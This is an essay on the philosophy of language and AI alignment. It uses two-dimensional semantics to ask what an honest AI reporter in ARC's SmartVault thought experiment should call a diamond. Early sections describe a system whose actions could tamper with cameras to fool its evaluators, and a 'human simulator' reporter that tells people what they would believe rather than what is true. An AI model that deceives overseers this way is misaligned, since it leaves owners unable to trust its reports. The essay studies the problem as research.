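# Role or Referent: Two-Dimensional Semantics and What a Truthful AI Reporter Should Say Is a Diamond

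## The question and the background it needs

Two-dimensional semantics is an approach in the philosophy of language that gives a word two kinds of meaning where older theories gave it one. For example, people use "diamond" for whatever plays a certain role in their lives and theories, that of the hard, clear, expensive stone used in rings and cutting tools. They also use it for a particular material, carbon with a particular crystal structure, which has in fact played that role. As long as the role and the material go together, nobody has to say which one they mean. An AI system that models the world in its own way, and that people rely on for true answers, could encounter something that fits one meaning but not the other.

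### The SmartVault

The setting comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on aligning powerful machine-learning systems. The paper describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. Its many sensors and actuators combine in ways too complicated for a person to follow. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The core of that system is the *predictor*, a learned model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge which forecasts look good, and a second model learns to predict those judgments. A search procedure then looks for actions whose forecasts the second model scores highly.

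The score depends only on the picture, so actions that swap the diamond for a fake or rig the camera can still score well. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast what a rigged camera will display unless the rigging showed up somewhere in its *world model*, its internal representation of what is going on. More cameras help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues expect that a capable enough system might find plans that fool those too. They also dislike a setup in which the owner keeps buying sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI.

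Their alternative is to give the predictor a second output, the *reporter*, which shares all the computation used to work out what is happening but answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy scenes, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it keeps answering correctly in scenes that nobody can follow.

Two very different reporters would pass that training. ARC supposes that the predictor and the humans both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, used to calculate how likely each value is given the observations. The *direct translator* converts the values the predictor has computed into values for the variables people use, and answers from those. The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and answers with what a person would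 conclude from them. If a thief rigs the camera and takes the diamond, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is still there. On the easy scenes they give the same answers, so both get the same training signal. If the people who label the scenes ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

The distinction is still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under a wide range of oversight quality, uses it unchanged.

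### Ontology mismatch

Direct translation, which seems like the obvious goal, requires a mapping from the AI's model of the world to the human one. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the report, identifies learning this mapping as the core difficulty.

In ARC's diamond example, a person's model has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. Translating from the predictor's model to the person's then means going through the positions to find the diamond, checking which of the person's options its coordinates fall under, and setting the person's variable to that option. More generally, an *ontology mismatch* occurs when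 an AI's world model does not consist of the concepts people use.

In the loop, "find the diamond" is trivial if the entry at some position reads "diamond". But if the entries instead list atoms and bonds, an illustration that goes beyond ARC's example, the translator needs a rule for which arrangements count as diamond, and the loop omits this step. The predictor has no such rule, because forecasting the video never required one. The rule has to come from the people who ask the question or from whatever the reporter learned in training.

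Christiano and colleagues find tidy mismatches like this one useful to think about, but don't expect them to occur. ARC's examples pair humans who think in terms of rigid bodies and simple fluids with an AI that models only atoms and the void, and humans who use the standard model of physics with an AI that models vibrating strings. They also imagine an AI that makes long-range social forecasts from alien principles about memes, without any variable for what an individual person wants. They worry most about a messy mismatch that no one could describe as a higher or lower level of abstraction. The diamond made of atoms is therefore a best case, and if nobody can decide what the reporter should answer there, the messy cases will not be easier.

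### True answers and honest answers

Two standards for a reporter's answer are easy to run together. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, whose title refers to a theorem about what feedback on behaviour can guarantee, define both. They use one diagram of variables for how the environment really works and another for how the AI system represents it. A question asks for the value of some variable Y. The answer y is *truthful* if Y really does have the value y. It is *honest* if y is the value that the system's own model makes most probable:

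Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations), for every possible value y′

where Pr is probability according to the system's model, and the observations are whatever the system has in front of it when it answers.

Friedl and colleagues use the running example of a weather reporter that reads temperature, rainfall and wind speed from a station. If the wind gauge jams at zero and nothing in the system's model reflects the fault, "no wind" may be an honest but false answer on a gusty day. (In the paper's version, the system learns of the fault and adjusts.) If the system's model makes wind likely, answering "no wind" is dishonest even if the air happens to be still. They also prove that in suitable environments, where the system is in a position to work out Y, its honest answers are exactly the true ones once it is capable enough.

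None of this fixes what "diamond" means. The definitions assume that the system and the environment share one set of variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch, and that a question unambiguously picks out one variable in a common language. In discussing the limitations of their work, Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be when the variable in the question matches nothing in the system's world model. The difficulty with "diamond" is more that it may have too many matches. One variable could record whether the vault holds something that does a diamond's job, and another whether it holds carbon of the right structure. A reporter could be truthful and honest about either. So even if the predictor has every relevant physical fact right and the reporter holds nothing back, it is still unclear what the reporter should answer.

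### Rigid designators and Twin Earth

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the text of lectures he gave in 1970, introduced the *rigid designator*, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. A possible world is a way things might have been, and Kripke insists that people stipulate such worlds rather than discover them. "Nixon" is rigid because nobody else might have been Nixon, but "the US president in 1970" picks out different men in different worlds, since Hubert Humphrey might have been president then.

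The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rigid Designators* gives the example of "Hesperus", an old name for Venus. Venus is also the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky. If cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, that description might have picked out Mars, but "Hesperus" would still have picked out Venus. This is true whatever the inhabitants of the dusty world would have called anything, because speakers in the actual world are using their own name to talk about that world.

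*Naming and Necessity* extends the idea from people and planets to kinds of stuff. Gold has atomic number 79. Kripke thinks gold would still have been an element if the mountains that in fact contain it had instead contained iron pyrites ("fool's gold") or some better counterfeit. The mountains would then have contained something else that looked like gold. He allows for a "fool's water" as well, and he applies the verdict to actual substances as well as imagined ones. Conversely, explorers might have been wrong about every property by which they first identified tigers, including the four legs and the tawny coat, and the animals would still be tigers.

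Kripke illustrates a complication with cats. Cats might turn out to be demons, and people should then conclude that cats are demons. But given that cats are in fact animals, a world where all the cat-shaped things are demons has no cats. So what a word for a kind refers to depends on facts about its users' surroundings, including ones that none of them has discovered.

Hilary Putnam reached a very similar view with a science-fiction example. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), he imagines Twin Earth, a planet like Earth in nearly every respect, down to people who speak English. But the liquid they call "water" has a long and complicated chemical formula, abbreviated as XYZ. It fills the lakes and falls as rain, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water. The longer *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) adds that it tastes like water and quenches thirst. Putnam holds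 that XYZ is not water despite these similarities.

He also runs the clock back to 1750, before chemistry could separate the liquids. An Earth speaker and a duplicate on Twin Earth may then share every thought and feeling about what they call "water", and even so one is talking about H2O and the other about XYZ. The deciding factor, for Putnam, is whether a sample is the *same liquid* as the samples that speakers have been pointing to, and it may take any amount of science to find that out. He sets out two theories of what happens when a speaker points at a glass and explains, "This is water":

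- The world-relative theory: in any world W, a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as what the speaker points at in W.
- The fixed theory: in any world W, a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as what the speaker points at in the actual world.

On the world-relative theory, water is H2O in the actual world but would be XYZ in a world where XYZ fills the glass. On the fixed theory, water is H2O in every world, so XYZ would not be water even in a world where it fills the lakes. Putnam chooses the fixed theory, which makes "water" rigid in Kripke's sense.

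Putnam argues partly from what people care about and whom they trust. Most people, he observes, want a gold wedding ring to be gold and not just to look it, though few of them could test the metal, so they rely on those who can. He also imagines a piece of metal that could have passed for gold by every method the Greeks had, and maintains that it wasn't gold even then. A few experiments in which the metal behaved unlike the rest of his gold would have led Archimedes to suspect this, and Putnam has no doubt that Archimedes would have agreed once someone also told him that its molecular structure was different. The owner of a SmartVault, with a reporter to consult, is in roughly the position of the person with the ring, but that does not yet show which fact the owner wants to know.

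Many philosophers reject the verdict. John Searle argued that after the discovery of H2O, people could either tie "water" to the formula or let it cover anything with water's familiar properties. He found the looser use more natural for Twin Earth, since its ice cream would also differ in its chemistry and visitors would still want to call it ice cream. Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's essentialism, the doctrine that a kind of stuff has an underlying nature it could not lack. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without this doctrine, Putnam loses the support for his intuition about Twin Earth.

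### Two readings of "diamond"

In an example invented for this report, the vault contains such a substance. According to the predictor's world model, the stone on the pedestal contains no carbon but is as clear and hard as any diamond and cuts what diamonds cut. Jewellers and their customers are content with it even when they know exactly what it is. Someone asks the reporter, "Is there a diamond in the vault?"

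On the *role reading*, the question is about whatever plays the diamond role, meaning the properties, effects and uses by which people pick diamonds out, and the answer is yes. On the *referent reading*, the question is about the stuff that the word "diamond" in fact refers to, and the answer is no. The answers can also be reversed. If a lump of the right carbon crystal were so altered that nobody would recognise it, wear it or put it in a tool, the answer would be yes on the referent reading and no on the role reading. *Naming and Necessity* discusses a similar case, "polywater", a supposed form of water then reported from the Soviet Union. Kripke counts it as water if it is the same substance, however different it looks.

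An ordinary glass fake is not a diamond on either reading. It looks right on camera, but it scratches easily and loses its price as soon as anyone tests it, so it doesn't do a diamond's job. The role reading therefore differs from the human simulator, which answers yes whenever a person watching the video would take the stone for a diamond. A person who asks about the role wants to know what is really on the pedestal and what it can do.

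The role reading also differs from Putnam's world-relative theory. That theory and its rival differ about other worlds, but they give the same result for a stone in the actual world, because W is then the actual world. A local impostor with the wrong microstructure fails the same-stuff test on both. The role reading is more permissive, because a stone that does the job counts as a diamond whether or not it is the same stuff as the usual examples.

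### A kind of stuff, or one particular stone

ARC's question was about *the* diamond, which can also require that the original stone still be in the vault. Suppose a thief swaps the owner's diamond for another genuine diamond of equal quality. The vault still contains a diamond on both the role and referent readings, but it is a different stone, and an owner who inherited the first one may mind a great deal.

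Whether a diamond is the same stone as before is a question about one object and its history, such as whether it remains the same stone after being recut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that using a name for one individual at different times carries a commitment to identity through time, which some philosophers deny. Kripke also treats single objects separately from kinds. In his view, a thing made of molecules might have ended up in the Kremlin, or in pieces, but nothing could have been that very thing without being made of molecules. We can take up the question about kinds without settling any of this. Putnam remarks in a footnote that his argument requires only that the same natural kind, not the same individual, exist in more than one possible world.

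### The question to be decided

So the question is about a kind of stuff. A person asks a reporter whether there is a diamond in the vault, and the reporter can draw on a world model in which the diamond stuff no longer fills the diamond role. Which answer is truthful?

The first step is to set out the possible answers in a table whose columns are the primary and secondary intensions of two-dimensional semantics, two functions from possible worlds to what a word picks out. Filling in the table requires a written account of what the diamond role includes. With that account, one can look for *divergence cases*, situations in which the primary and secondary readings give different answers, and examine experiments and trade rules for signs of which reading people use. That evidence bears on which reading to choose, and also on whether a choice is necessary, since ARC limits its own problem to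 questions with an unambiguous answer. Testing which reading a trained reporter has learned comes last, because only the divergence cases can reveal it.

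## Drawing up the table of answers: primary and secondary intensions

The *extension* of an expression is what it applies to in the actual world. A name's extension is its bearer, a general term's is the class of things it applies to, and a sentence's is its truth value. An *intension* is a function from possible worlds to extensions. *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, a survey by the philosopher David Chalmers, illustrates the difference with an example from W. V. Quine. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals, so they have the same extension, but their intensions differ because there could have been creatures with hearts and no kidneys.

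Kripke's rigid designators show that a word's intension can fail to capture what a competent speaker understands by it. "Water" and "H2O" pick out the same stuff in every possible world, so they have the same intension, yet chemists had to discover that water is H2O. In two-dimensional semantics, a word's intension itself depends on how the world turns out. If the liquid in the lakes turns out to be XYZ, "water" has an intension that picks out XYZ in every world.

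A *two-dimensional intension* records this dependence. It is a function from pairs of worlds to extensions:

F(v, w) = what the word picks out in w, considered as counterfactual, if v is considered as actual

The two ways of supposing a world match two kinds of conditional in English. To consider a world as actual is to ask what *is* the case if things turn out that way. To consider it as counterfactual is to hold the real facts fixed and ask what *would have been* the case if things had been that way. *The Components of Content* (Chalmers 2002) combines them into one question about any sentence: if v is actual, would the sentence have been true if w had obtained?

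Writing @ for the real world, both of the functions we need can be read off F:

secondary intension: Sec(w) = F(@, w)

primary intension: Prim(w) = F(w, w)

### The table for "diamond"

This example, modelled on Putnam's Twin Earth, uses two worlds. In world A, the stones in mines, rings and cutting tools are made of a carbon lattice, C. In world B, they have always been made of another material, X, which contains no carbon but passes every test people have. The people of the two worlds are otherwise alike, and both use the word "diamond" for their stones. We assume that the real world is like A.

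| | A considered as counterfactual | B considered as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| **A considered as actual** | C | C |
| **B considered as actual** | X | X |

For the top row, suppose the stones turn out to be C. Then diamond is C, which gives the top left cell. Now keep that supposition and imagine the mines had held X instead. By Kripke's and Putnam's reasoning, X would merely have looked like diamond, so the entry is still C.

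In the bottom row, we suppose that every stone anybody has ever mined, sold or worn as a diamond turns out to be X. We should then conclude that diamond is X, since it would be odd to conclude that there have never been any diamonds. The bottom right cell is therefore X. The bottom left cell is also X, because if diamond is X, a world with C in its mines has only a diamond look-alike there.

Each entry gives the material that would count as diamond, whether or not the world contains any. If B contains no C, then B has no diamonds by the top row's standard.

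Since the real world is A, the secondary intension is the top row (C in A, C in B). The primary intension is the diagonal from top left to bottom right (C in A, X in B). If the real world were B, the secondary intension would be the bottom row, but the diagonal would be the same. So a person can in principle work out the diagonal without knowing which world is real, although philosophers dispute how far anyone can do this without inquiry.

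The two functions differ only in column B, where the top row has C and the diagonal has X. Chalmers is not certain that Kripke and Putnam are right about such cases. He accepts the common view for the sake of discussion, but thinks one could argue that water might have been XYZ. Searle's looser use of "water" also suggests this. If the top right cell has X instead, the top row and the diagonal are identical, and "diamond" has no significant second dimension.

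A plain description behaves in just that way. Here is the table for "hardest clear gemstone", assuming that C is the hardest one in A and X is the hardest one in B:

| | A considered as counterfactual | B considered as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| **A considered as actual** | C | X |
| **B considered as actual** | C | X |

The rows are the same because, in any world, the phrase applies to whatever is hardest there, regardless of which world is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) shows the same pattern with "the inaugural speaker in 2009", which refers to Obama, McCain or Clinton depending on who won the election in the world under discussion.

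"Hardest clear gemstone" therefore matches "diamond" on the diagonal but not in the top row. "Carbon lattice C" has C in all four cells, so it matches "diamond" in the top row but not on the diagonal.

At the real world, the primary and secondary intensions always agree. Prim(@) and Sec(@) are both F(@, @), which is the top left cell of this table. Chalmers uses this to answer the worry that a single thought could be both true and false. But it also makes it harder to read a reporter's two possible answers directly off the table, because a reporter mostly answers questions about the real world.

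### A necessary truth that people learn by experience

The same two worlds give a truth value to each sentence in each cell:

| | A actual, A counterfactual | A actual, B counterfactual | B actual, A counterfactual | B actual, B counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is carbon | true | true | false | false |
| Diamond is the stuff in the rings | true | false | false | true |

"Diamond is carbon" is true throughout the row for the real world, so it could not have been false. Kripke made truths of this kind famous. In the lecture notes *Contextual two-dimensionalism*, Speaks (2009) raises roughly this puzzle about them: if there is no way the world could be that would make a statement false, what is the evidence for it supposed to rule out?

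Evidence rules out rows of the table. Before anyone had analysed the stones, people could not tell whether they were in row A or row B. On the diagonal, "diamond is carbon" is true at A and false at B, so it was an open question. Chemical analysis showed that the real world is like A, and no further experience is needed to know that the sentence is true in every column of that row.

According to Chalmers, a sentence is necessary if its secondary intension is true at every world. It is *a priori*, or knowable without evidence from experience, if its primary intension is true at every world considered as actual. Sentences like "diamond is carbon" are necessary but not *a priori*.

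"Diamond is the stuff in the rings" has the reverse pattern. It is false in one cell of the top row, since the rings might have held X, but true everywhere on the diagonal. If being the stuff in the rings fixed the word's reference, people could know the sentence was true without examining any stones, even though it might have been false.

On one common view, a proposition is a set of possible worlds. Frank Jackson, who with Chalmers did most to develop the general theory, takes this view, and so holds that "diamond is carbon" expresses two propositions, one that is necessary and one that people have to learn, but none that is both. Scott Soames, a critic of the theory, objects that it therefore leaves Kripke's examples unexplained. For a reporter it may be enough that one sentence can have two truth conditions, because the reporter has to choose which one to use when answering.

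### What a row stands for

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* notes wide agreement about the columns. The theories differ on the rows, and they can give different entries for the same table.

David Kaplan designed his theory for words such as "I" and "now". The rows of his table are contexts of use, each with a speaker, a time and a place in some world. If Joe says "I am hungry now", his words are true if Joe is hungry at that moment, and if Diana says the same words later, they are true if she is hungry then. Kaplan uses *character* for the function that maps each context to what the words express in it. "I am here now" is true in every context, although the speaker could have been somewhere else.

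But Kaplan holds that names and natural kind words have a constant character. On his view, "diamond" has C in all four cells, because a word that people used for X would be a different word from ours. His framework therefore gives us the table's layout, but not the entries in our bottom row.

One way to get that row back is to treat "diamond" as a hidden indexical, like "I". Speaks finds this approach in Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* (1996), which suggests that "water" works roughly like "dthat[the dominant clear drinkable liquid in our environment]". With Kaplan's operator "dthat", the description picks out a referent, and only that referent matters in other worlds.

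Gareth Evans, and later Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone, took a different approach, based on the word "actually". Evans introduced the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. Somebody else might have invented it, so "Julius invented the zip" is contingent in the ordinary sense, which Evans called superficial. But he called the sentence deeply necessary, because anyone who understands the name can see that it is true, provided that exactly one person invented the zip.

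Davies and Humberstone gave this contrast a logic in which a row stands for the choice of which world to label as the actual one. In a simplified but equivalent form that Chalmers gives, the rules are:

- "Actually P" is true at (v, w) if and only if P is true at (v, v).
- "Necessarily P" is true at (v, w) if and only if P is true at (v, u) for every world u.
- "Fixedly actually P" is true at (v, w) if and only if P is true at (u, u) for every world u.

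"Necessarily" thus requires a sentence to be true all along a row, and "fixedly actually" requires it to be true all along the diagonal. Davies and Humberstone tentatively suggest that "water" might abbreviate a description like "the actual chemical kind" of the liquid that falls from clouds and flows in rivers. Similarly, "diamond" would mean something like "the actual material of the hard, clear stones in rings", and its table would be the one above. They did not extend this treatment to ordinary proper names.

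The operators "dthat" and "actual" produce the same entries in the table, but Speaks reports an objection from Soames that applies only to "actual". People in other possible worlds can presumably have beliefs about diamond even if they have none about our world. If "diamond" meant "the *actual* material of such-and-such stones", with "actual" referring to our world, every belief about diamond would also be a belief about our world. So two theories can fill in every cell the same way and still differ on what a person who uses the word has in mind.

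Robert Stalnaker's rows are worlds in which somebody makes the same utterance, with whatever meaning it has there. The diagonal proposition is true at a world if the utterance, as people there use it, is true there. For example, the diagonal proposition for "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is false at a world where "Hesperus" names Mark Twain and "Phosphorus" names George Bush. Stalnaker uses the diagonal to explain what a listener who is unsure of the words can learn from an assertion. The diagonal shows how the facts determine what the words mean, but he doesn't regard it as part of that meaning.

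In the epistemic version, which Chalmers and Jackson defend, a row is a *scenario*, a very specific hypothesis about our own world that we cannot rule out by reasoning alone. Let D be a complete description of the scenario. Chalmers counts the primary intension of a sentence S as true there if a person who accepted D ought, after ideal reflection, to accept S. A stricter definition requires that "if D, then S" be a priori. To avoid begging the question, D has to describe the stones in more neutral terms, without the word "diamond" or any other word whose primary and secondary intensions could differ.

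Chalmers and Jackson differ about whose intension this is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson wants to explain how members of a community coordinate their use of a word, so he looks for a rule they share. When somebody asks for the salt, for instance, everyone knows roughly which white grains to pass. Chalmers assigns a primary intension to one person's use of a word on one occasion, and it may be idiosyncratic. One table for "diamond" might serve every SmartVault owner on Jackson's version, whereas two owners could need different tables on Chalmers's.

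### A world where "diamond" means glass

Stalnaker's diagonal and Chalmers's primary intension both give X in world B, so the difference between them is easy to miss. They differ in a third world, G, where the mines and rings contain C, exactly as in A, but people call those stones "brilliants" and use the word "diamond" for window glass.

People in G use the sentence "Diamond is carbon" to mean that window glass is carbon, which is false, so Stalnaker's diagonal proposition is false at G. To evaluate the primary intension, we ask what *we* should say if our own stones turn out to be like the stones in G. Those stones are C, so we should say that diamond is carbon, and the primary intension is true at G. Chalmers makes the point with a world where "water is solid" means that snow is white. The diagonal proposition is true there if snow is white, whatever state the water is in.

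| Version | What a row stands for | "Diamond" in row B | "Diamond" in row G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | a context of use | C | C |
| Davies and Humberstone, if "diamond" contains a hidden "actual" | the world labelled as actual | X | C |
| Stalnaker | a world where people use the word, with its meaning there | X | glass |
| Epistemic | a hypothesis about our own world | X | C, for a speaker who does not defer to others |

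The last cell needs its qualification because some speakers use a word to mean whatever the people around them mean by it. Chalmers agrees that if such a speaker learns that the community uses "diamond" for glass, they should conclude that diamond is glass. Most people who buy diamonds may use the word this way, since they rely on experts. For such speakers, the epistemic version and Stalnaker's give the same answer at G.

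Stephen Yablo doubts that the two can be kept apart even for other speakers. He argues that, by ordinary standards, it is a priori that if "wing" as I use it actually means tail, and horses have tails, then horses have wings. If so, our judgements about a scenario depend on how people use words there, and Chalmers's primary intension becomes something like Stalnaker's diagonal. Chalmers replies that nothing about the anatomy of horses follows from a fact about the word "wing". In his view, Yablo assumes that the word has the same content where the conditional mentions it and where the conditional uses it. The reply seems right about horses, but it is less clear whether people reliably make the distinction when they judge imaginary cases.

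Even for "1 + 1 = 2", Stalnaker's diagonal is false in some worlds, such as those where "1" stands for 3 and "2" stands for 7. The diagonal therefore can't mark what people can know without experience. Stalnaker once said that it could, but later withdrew the claim. If people started calling glass "diamond", a reporter using Stalnaker's diagonal would count glass in the vault as diamond, while one using the primary intension of our present word would not, at least for speakers who don't defer.

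### Centred worlds

So far, each row of the table has been a whole world, but a world alone doesn't settle the reference of a word that depends on who is speaking. Chalmers imagines a world with H2O in the oceans of one planet and XYZ in the oceans of another. Even with a complete description of this world, a reader couldn't work out whether water is H2O or XYZ, because the description leaves out which planet the reader is on.

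The same thing happens with stones. Suppose that a single world has C in the mines of one planet and X in the mines of another. The role of diamond might be something like "the hard, clear stones that are mined and worn among us", and nothing in the description of the world says who "we" are. The usual remedy is a *centred world*, a world with a marked individual and a marked time. Formally it is a triple:

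⟨w, a, t⟩, where w is a world, a is an individual in it and t is a time

The idea of a centred world goes back to Quine, who used a point in space and time as the centre, and David Lewis gave it its present form. Chalmers compares the centre to a "you are here" marker. For an utterance, the centre is the speaker at the time of speaking. So when somebody asks a reporter about a diamond, "us" means the people around the asker at that time.

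Only the worlds in the rows need a centre. Once the centred world has fixed that diamond is C, an ordinary world contains everything needed to determine where its diamond would be. Strictly, then, the diagonal pairs each centred world with the same world without its centre.

A centre may not be enough to settle what a word picks out. Laura Schroeter asks what "water" picks out if the speaker's surroundings contain both H2O and XYZ. She argues that, by ordinary standards, the answer depends on which of them has been causally connected with the speaker's own use of the word. If so, the word has to exist in the scenario, contrary to what the epistemic version claims. The objection is awkward for a jewellery trade that handles both C and X, because the marked person may have met both materials without knowing it.

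Like the world-relative theory of "water", the primary intension is stricter than the role reading. Chalmers considers a person who lives among lakes of XYZ but has an isolated quantity of H2O in his pool. If we turn out to be in that situation, Chalmers says, we should reject "there is water in my pool", because "water" refers to the XYZ that fills the lakes and the pool contains H2O.

Similarly, if the owner of a vault lives among stones made of C, a single stone of X in the vault is not a diamond on either intension, though it is one on the role reading. The primary intension would count it as a diamond only if X filled the role in the owner's surroundings generally.

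The centre also includes a time, so one could mark a person who lives long after X has replaced C in every mine and ring. It is harder to say what "diamond" would pick out for that person. In the XYZ scenario, Chalmers specifies that the liquid in the oceans "is and always has been" XYZ. The table for A and B rests on the same assumption, so it has no row for a world where the material changes partway through.

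## Writing down the role: what counts as doing the job of diamond

The table has X in world B because X does the job of diamond there. To apply the table to a new material, we have to say what that job is. One way is to turn people's shared beliefs about diamond into a definition. Another is to skip the definition and rely on what speakers would say about cases described in detail.

### Lewis's method

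Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, set out to define the new words that a scientific theory introduces, using only words that people already understood. The old words can be of any kind, and they need not describe anything observable. For a theory with one new word, t, the method has three steps:

1. Write the whole theory as a single sentence, T[t].
2. Replace t throughout with a variable, which gives T[x]. Anything that satisfies T[x] *realizes* the theory.
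3. Define t as the one thing that realizes the theory: t = the unique x such that T[x].

If nothing comes close to realizing the theory, the word names nothing. Lewis's example is "phlogiston", the substance that early chemists thought things gave off when they burned.

Another of his examples is closer to diamond. Suppose physiologists posit a hormone without knowing its composition. They say only that certain cells secrete it under certain conditions and that it regulates certain reactions. Biochemists later find that one substance with a known formula, and nothing else, does all this. It then follows logically that the hormone is that substance, so nobody has to assume this as an extra law. A direct translator could get its missing rule for diamond in the same way. People supply the role, the predictor's world model shows which arrangement of atoms fills it, and the translator infers that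 this arrangement is diamond.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, applies the method to everyday words for mental states, such as "pain", which, like "diamond", did not enter the language as part of a scientific theory. He admits that it is a myth that someone introduced these words to explain behaviour, but he thinks it is a good myth if the words mean what they would have meant had it been true. In place of a scientific theory, he collects platitudes that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. A few of them may be wrong, so he requires only that most of them hold.

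As an illustration, here is a list for diamond:

1. x is clear and sparkles when cut.
2. x scratches glass, steel and almost everything else, and hardly anything scratches x.
3. x works well in saws and drills for hard materials.
4. People who know what x is are happy to wear it and pay a high price for it.
5. x is a single kind of material, and its inner structure explains its hardness and its sparkle.
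6. x is the stuff that miners have been digging up and jewellers have been selling under the name "diamond".

In the real world, the carbon lattice C satisfies all six clauses, while ordinary glass fails at least the second, third, fourth and sixth. If "most" means at least five, a material can pass in seven ways, by satisfying all six clauses or exactly five of them. Whoever writes the list can also make a clause compulsory. Lewis considers doing this with a platitude about introspection, so that nothing that violates it would come near to realizing the theory. A drilling company might make the hardness clause compulsory.

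### When two materials do the job

Lewis's definition requires exactly one realizer. He imagines a detective who tells a story about three conspirators, using made-up names. If the story turned out to be true of two different trios, Lewis would be inclined to call it false and to say that the names refer to nobody. If the story contains a small mistake and so fits no trio perfectly, the names refer to the trio that fits best, provided the fit is close enough and no other trio fits equally well.

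For diamond, this rule has odd results. Suppose that the stones in mines and shops are C, and that the vault contains the stone of X from the earlier example, which does everything a diamond does. The result depends on whether clause 6 is on the list and whether the word needs a single best fit:

| | All six clauses | Without clause 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the best fit counts, and only if it has no equal** | C is diamond, X is not | neither is diamond |
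| **Anything that satisfies at least five clauses counts** | both are diamond | both are diamond |

The top right cell is hard to accept because it means that one new material could make it false that anyone has ever owned a diamond.

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis regards the demand for a unique realizer as an empirical claim about how people use words. He suggests testing it by finding out what they would say if they came to think that a theory had several realizers. Calling the theory false would support him, while calling it true would support Rudolf Carnap, whose older treatment has the word name one of the realizers, though nothing settles which. In the case of diamond, people who learned about X might call both materials diamond, or only C, but they would hardly conclude that there are no diamonds.

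The role reading can therefore use Lewis's list without his demand for uniqueness. There is a diamond in the vault if and only if the vault contains a piece of material that, in its present condition, satisfies enough of the clauses. The phrase "in its present condition" excludes a lump of C so altered that nobody could recognise or use it.

Lewis's definition also differs from the table for "diamond" in how it treats other worlds. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, a defined word names whatever uniquely realizes the theory in the world under discussion. So "diamond" would name X in world B even when we consider B as counterfactual, just as "hardest clear gemstone" does. Lewis sees that this invites equivocation. "Made of diamond" could mean "made of what 'diamond' names in our world", which gives the secondary intension, or "made of what it names in the world under discussion", which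 gives the primary one. His definition gives the top row of our table only if we add the word "actual".

### Verdicts instead of a definition

*Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson, 2001) defends an approach that needs no definition. If speakers know enough about the appearance, behavior and structure of the materials around them, and about their own dealings with those materials, they can work out whether diamond is C. They can reach similar verdicts about the scenarios in the epistemic version. Chalmers says that a short description of a primary intension is usually an approximation to which someone will find a counterexample.

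The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jackson compares the skill to a sense of grammar. People can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to state the rule, and a linguist works out the rule from their judgements, ignoring slips. The list for diamond could similarly serve as a first draft to test against people's judgements. For instance, if people reject every clear, costly stone that turns out to be soft, then clause 2 should probably be compulsory.

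The description of a scenario has to avoid words whose primary and secondary intensions could differ, so strictly it can't use "carbon" or "diamond". But Chalmers allows plenty of everyday words, such as "friend", "philosopher" and "square", so "ring" and "price" should be acceptable too. He borrows the technique of replacing scientific terms that break the rule with variables. Instead of naming carbon, we can write that there is a kind of atom that combines with others in such-and-such ways.

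The description also has to be complete. Chalmers and Jackson propose one known as PQTI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P is a full account of the microphysics, Q covers everyone's conscious experiences, I marks the subject and the time, and T says that this is all there is. Without T, nobody could conclude that there are no ghosts, because P, Q and I just don't mention any. Similarly, a list of a vault's contents can show the owner that there is *no* diamond inside only if the list is complete.

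No person could read a description of every particle in a vault, so people would have to base their verdicts on summaries. Whoever writes a summary must already have a view on which facts matter. If the summary gives the stone's hardness but not its origin, a reader who cares about origins can't give a proper verdict. Writing a summary therefore involves the same choices as writing a list.

### Appearance, effects and the human simulator

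The simplest role would be appearance alone, which means keeping only clause 1. Hardly anyone who buys a diamond would accept that. Clauses 2 and 3 add effects on other things, and clause 5 adds an explanation. A glass stone with a thin, very hard coating shows what the explanation contributes. It would scratch steel for a while, but its hardness would not come from the material that makes up most of it.

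The effects also distinguish the role reading from the human simulator. Suppose a thief takes the stone and leaves a perfect hologram. Everyone who watches the video believes there is a diamond on the pedestal, so the human simulator answers yes. But the hologram can't scratch anything or be set in a ring or a drill, so the answer on the role reading is no, regardless of how many people the hologram fools or for how long.

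Without the phrase "who know what x is" in clause 4, people's willingness to pay for the hologram would count in its favour. People's beliefs about the stone would then become part of the role, and the role reading would move closer to the human simulator.

Filming a scratch test would not make the two reporters agree either. A thief who can fake a diamond on the screen can presumably fake a scratch too. The human simulator would then report that the glass looks scratched, but the role depends on whether the glass is actually scratched.

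For some words, there is less difference between seeming to fill the role and filling it. Lewis suggests that "red" could be roughly defined as the property that tends to bring about the sensation of red. A hologram might well have that property, because the role of red consists of effects on observers, whereas the role of diamond consists mostly of effects on other things.

### Whose role, and from what date

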